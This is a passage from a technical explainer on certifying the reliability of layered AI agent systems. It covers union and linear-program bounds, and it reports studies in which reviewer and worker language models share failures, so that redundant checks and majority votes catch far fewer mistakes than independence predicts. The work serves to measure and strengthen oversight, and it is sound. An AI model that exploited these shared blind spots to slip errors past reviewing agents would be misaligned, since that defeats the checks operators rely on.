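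Bensalem and colleagues write that assuming independence overestimates the "joint failure probability", but they don't distinguish between two probabilities the term could mean. The assumption overestimates the chance that at least one layer fails and underestimates the chance that all of them fail together. If a shop uses its layers as successive chances to stop the same wrongful refund, the second probability matters, and multiplying the layers' individual failure probabilities gives too low an estimate of it.

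When a system needs three or more parts to all succeed, the product of their success rates is not a safe lower bound on the system's success rate, even if every pair of parts is positively correlated. Suppose three agents each succeed half the time, and each pair succeeds together 26 per cent of the time, slightly more than the 25 per cent expected under independence. All three might still succeed together only 2 per cent of the time, although the product is 12.5 per cent.

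### Four bounds for three layers

Bensalem and colleagues propose three layers for agents that act in the physical world. The user layer (U) checks a plan against the user's instructions and the rules. The operational layer (O) checks that the system may act in its surroundings, and the functional layer (F) keeps the system's movements within safe limits. For a robot in a care home, they assume success probabilities of 95, 90 and 92 per cent, whose product is 78.7 per cent. They also give four formulas that do not assume independence. In the table, p_O|U is the probability that the operational layer succeeds when the user layer has succeeded.

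| | Formula for the probability that all three layers succeed | Robot example | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | p_U + p_O + p_F − 2 | 77.0% | Each layer's success rate, from separate tests if necessary |
| B2 | B1 + the probabilities that each pair fails together | 83.0% | Runs that score both layers of each pair |
| B3 | 1 − the exact probability that any layer fails | 82.6% | The data for B2, and how often all three fail together |
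| B4 | p_U × p_O\|U × p_F\|OU | 85.7% | Each later layer's success rate in runs where the earlier ones succeeded |

B1 is the union bound. The three failure rates add up to 23 per cent, so the chance of any failure is at most 23 per cent. If no two layers ever fail in the same run, it is exactly 23 per cent, and B1 gives the true reliability.

B2 corrects for runs in which two layers fail, because the sum of failure rates counts those runs twice. It is an upper bound, although Bensalem and colleagues present it as a lower one. A run in which all three layers fail is counted three times in the sum and once in each of the three pairs, so the counts cancel and B2 treats the run as safe. In their example, B2 is 0.4 percentage points higher than the exact value from B3. Adding back only the two largest pair probabilities gives a valid lower bound, which is 81 per cent in this example.

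B3 and B4 are both exact, so they would agree if their assumed inputs were consistent. But B3 assumes that the first two layers fail together in 2 per cent of runs, which implies that p_O|U is 91.6 per cent, while B4 uses 94 per cent.

Bensalem and colleagues recommend B4 as the target because its factors follow the order of the checks. Suppose 950 of 1,000 runs pass the first layer, 893 of those pass the second, and 857 of those pass the third. Multiplying the three observed fractions gives 857/1,000, the share of runs that passed all three layers, which an analyst could have found by counting those runs. The separate factors do, however, show where failures arise. If only the last layer changes, the first two factors stay valid provided that layer cannot send a plan back for revision, but in this architecture it can.

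Sampling errors in the layer estimates also add up. If each success rate in B1 is known to within 2 points, the bound can be off by 6 points. The three estimates must share the error allowance δ. By Hoeffding's one-sided bound, keeping the total error in B1 to 2 points at 95 per cent confidence takes about 46,000 runs of each layer, while getting the same margin by testing the whole system takes about 3,700 runs. In B4, the other factors slightly reduce each error, so a 4-point error in p_O|U changes the result by about 3.6 points.

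Bensalem and colleagues regard combining intervals across layers as an open problem, partly because the estimation errors may be related. The union bound remains valid however the errors are related, so the difficulty is getting a narrow interval.

### When the assumption-free floor is zero

For m parts, B1 becomes the sum of their success probabilities minus m − 1. With four parts at 75 per cent, this lower bound is 3 − 3 = 0. If each part failed on a different quarter of the requests, one part would fail on each request, and a system that needs all four would never work. The system would work 75 per cent of the time if all four failed on the same quarter. The individual success rates are compatible with both cases, and also with the product of the four rates, 31.6 per cent.

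The floor is zero whenever the average reliability of the m parts is at most 1 − 1/m. When there are only a few very reliable parts, dropping the independence assumption barely lowers the bound. Four agents that are each 99 per cent reliable have a floor of 96 per cent, only 0.06 percentage points below the product of their reliabilities. With a hundred such agents, however, the floor is zero.

For redundant parts, the corresponding bound is no better than the bound for the most reliable part alone. Four agents that each succeed on 75 per cent of requests and back each other up could all fail on the same 25 per cent, although multiplying their failure rates as if they were independent gives 0.4 per cent. To certify any benefit from a reviewer, the shop needs data on how often the reviewer and the agent it reviews fail on the same request.

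### How often two agents fail together

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* measured this in 18,000 retail and financial missions, each handed from one agent to a second. The missions included applying a refund policy, adding up an order and checking a transaction limit. A fixed program, not a language model, checked whether each agent had broken a hard rule. The researchers recorded their hypotheses, sample sizes and analysis in their own code repository before the main experiment.

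The first agent always used Mistral Small 24B. The second used the same model, a smaller model from the same vendor, or a model from another vendor. There were 6,000 missions for each pairing. The odds ratio in the table is the odds that the second agent fails when the first has failed, divided by the odds that the second fails when the first has not. It would be 1 if the failures were independent.

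| Second agent | Its failure rate | Missions where both failed | Share of missions with any failure where both failed | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 37.2% | 36.3% | 90.0% | 784 |
| Same vendor (Ministral 8B) | 50.8% | 38.2% | 73.6% | 131 |
| Other vendor (Gemma 3 12B) | 36.9% | 33.1% | 79.4% | 107 |

When both agents used the same model, they both succeeded in 59.7 per cent of missions, while independence predicts 38.1 per cent. Both failed in 36.3 per cent, compared with a predicted 14.6, so at least one succeeded in 63.7 per cent, compared with a predicted 85.4. Assuming independence therefore underestimated how often both agents succeeded and overestimated how often at least one did.

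In a handoff, the first agent's mistake can cause the second one's, so the agents may fail together without sharing a weakness. The researchers therefore also tested two arrangements in which the agents worked separately. In the one with three workers, two copies of the same model both failed in 83 per cent of the missions where at least one failed, which cannot be explained by one agent passing its mistakes to another. As a check, the researchers kept the models of two workers fixed and changed the third's. The association between the two workers' failures did not change significantly.

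### Changing the model or the vendor

Using a different model significantly reduced the odds ratio in all three arrangements. But in the handoff experiment, the joint failure rate fell only from 36.3 to 33.1 per cent with Gemma, and it rose with Ministral, which made more mistakes itself. The reduction was clearer when the agents worked separately. With three workers, the share of failures that a pair had in common fell from 83 per cent to about 62 per cent with a different model from the same vendor and 64 per cent with one from another vendor.

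The researchers also predicted that two different models from one vendor would share more failures than models from different vendors. They report a null result because the differences were inconsistent across measures and arrangements. The odds ratio was 1.2 to 1.6 times as high for the same vendor in all three arrangements, but the difference was statistically significant in only one. This is weak evidence that the vendor makes no difference, because the study tested only one same-vendor replacement and one from a different vendor.

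The replacement models also differed in ability, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of using a different model from that of using a better or worse one. The researchers decided to emphasise the odds ratio after seeing the data, because the measure they had registered depends on how often each agent fails. The registered measure also dropped significantly between the same model and another vendor.

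*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), a larger comparison, reports that errors are more strongly correlated between models that share a developer or base architecture. The correlation is also higher between more accurate models, so using better agents will not necessarily make redundancy more effective.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) shows why a lower error correlation may bring little benefit. The study tested pairs of 15 open-weight models on true and false claims, using simple classifiers that read the models' internal activations. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another type, that share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent. The chance that both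 fail also depends on f₁f₂, so a reviewer from another family that makes more mistakes can cancel the benefit. A shop should therefore compare reviewers by how often they miss the agent's actual mistakes, not by vendor.

Adding reviewers helps less when their errors are correlated. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one statement follows from another in each of 1,000 items. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. By the design-effect formula used earlier for repeated tasks, nine such votes are equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent ones. The majority vote was right on 72.0 per cent of the items, and the best single model on 71.8 per cent. If the models' errors had been independent, the majority would have been right on about 94 per cent.

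All nine were wrong on 51 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. People also disagree on many of the items, but differences in difficulty explained only a small part of the gap between actual and predicted accuracy.

### A floor from measured joint successes

If the shop knows how often some of its agents succeed together, it can improve on B1 without assuming independence. Suppose three agents each succeed in 60 per cent of missions, and each pair succeeds together in 46.5 per cent. Agent 2 then succeeds in 46.5 of the 60 percentage points where agent 1 succeeds, and so does agent 3. These two sets of missions must overlap by at least 46.5 + 46.5 − 60 = 33 points, so all three agents succeed in at least 33 per cent of missions, whereas B1 would give a lower bound of zero.

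*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* extends this reasoning with a linear program, a standard method for finding the smallest or largest value of a sum under linear constraints. With m agents, a mission has 2ᵐ possible outcomes, such as "agents 1 and 3 succeed, agent 2 fails". The unknowns are the probabilities of these outcomes, which cannot be negative, must add up to 1, and must match every measured success rate for a single agent or a group. The program finds the smallest probability that all agents succeed under these constraints. This is the highest lower bound the measurements can support, because some set of outcome probabilities matches them all and has exactly this reliability.

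Measured rates contain sampling error, so each rate gets a Clopper–Pearson interval, with the error allowance δ divided among the intervals. The program then finds the lowest reliability over all outcome probabilities whose rates lie within the intervals. With probability at least 1 − δ, every interval contains its true rate. The true outcome probabilities are then among those searched, so the minimum cannot exceed the true reliability, however the agents' failures are related.

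The main demonstration used 717 missions with four workers that shared a model. All four succeeded in 53.3 per cent of them.

| Measured rates | Possible range if the rates were exact | Certified floor (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| Single agents and pairs (10 rates) | 50.8–55.7% | 24.55% |
| Also groups of three (14 rates) | 52.7–53.4% | 41.16% |

The ranges in the middle column are narrow, so most of the gap between the certified floors and 53.3 per cent comes from sampling error. Adding more rates can lower the floor, because each interval gets a smaller share of δ. An analyst can prevent this by fixing the shares in advance for the largest set of rates they might use. Fixing them for ten rates lowers the floor from 24.55 to 23.57 per cent.

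All four workers attempted every mission, so the researchers could also have counted the missions in which all four succeeded. The one-sided Clopper–Pearson limit from that count is about 50 per cent, well above 41.16 per cent. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* recommends the direct count when the whole system has run. The linear program is useful when the shop has tested its agents together only in smaller groups.

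The same program can find the largest probability that all the agents fail, which is the bound a redundant design needs. However, the number of outcomes doubles with each agent, from 16 for four agents to about 10¹⁵ for fifty.

### When more data make a certificate worse

Another approach fits a model of how failures depend on each other. A common choice is the one-factor Gaussian copula, which gives each agent a hidden score that combines a shared random part with its own. The agent fails when its score falls below a threshold. The analyst chooses the thresholds and the weight of the shared part to match the measured rates for single agents and pairs, then calculates how often all the agents succeed.

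For the three agents at 60 per cent, the fitted model gives 39.2 per cent, but the same single and pair rates are compatible with any value from 33.0 to 46.5 per cent. If the true value is 33.0 per cent, running more missions narrows the interval around 39.2 until it excludes the true value.

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* simulated this worst case 200 times at each of four sample sizes. The Gaussian model's lower limit should have been at or below the true reliability in 95 per cent of simulations, but it was in only 36 per cent with 250 missions and 1 per cent with 2,000. When the simulated failures did follow the Gaussian model, the proportion stayed between 94 and 96 per cent. No test that uses only single and pair rates could distinguish the two cases. The linear program's floor was valid in every simulation.

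Language models can also all fail together more often than a Gaussian model fitted to pairs of them predicts. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 language models on 330 mathematics problems. All of them failed on 17 problems, or 5.2 per cent, whereas the Gaussian models predicted 2.1 to 2.3 per cent. The gap was absent for pairs and grew with the size of the group. Seventeen problems are few, and any with a wrong reference answer would also count as shared failures. But Chen also proves that pairwise failure rates cannot determine how often three or more models all fail. A shop that relies on several reviewers therefore has to measure how often they all miss the same mistake.

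### What the certificate still assumes about missions

The linear program allows any dependence between agents within a mission, but its Clopper–Pearson intervals require the missions to be i.i.d. and their number to be fixed in advance. The anytime-valid betting method from *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, described earlier, requires neither. But its bets are on whether the whole system succeeds in each mission, so it cannot combine separate tests of the parts into a certificate.

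The researchers checked the i.i.d. assumption by looking for correlations between each agent's failures in nearby missions. The largest design effect was 1.15, so there was little sign of dependence. They then recalculated the floor of 41.16 per cent assuming a design effect of 1.5, which reduces the 717 missions to an effective sample size of 478, and got 38.47 per cent. This is useful for showing how sensitive the floor is to dependence, but the new floor is not guaranteed, because an effective sample size is not a count of independent missions.

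The check also covers only dependence that appeared during the test campaign, which ran for about four hours on one day. If a shop's agents all call the same provider, an outage or an unannounced model update could make them all fail in many missions in a row. Joint success rates measured when no such event occurred would not reflect this risk.
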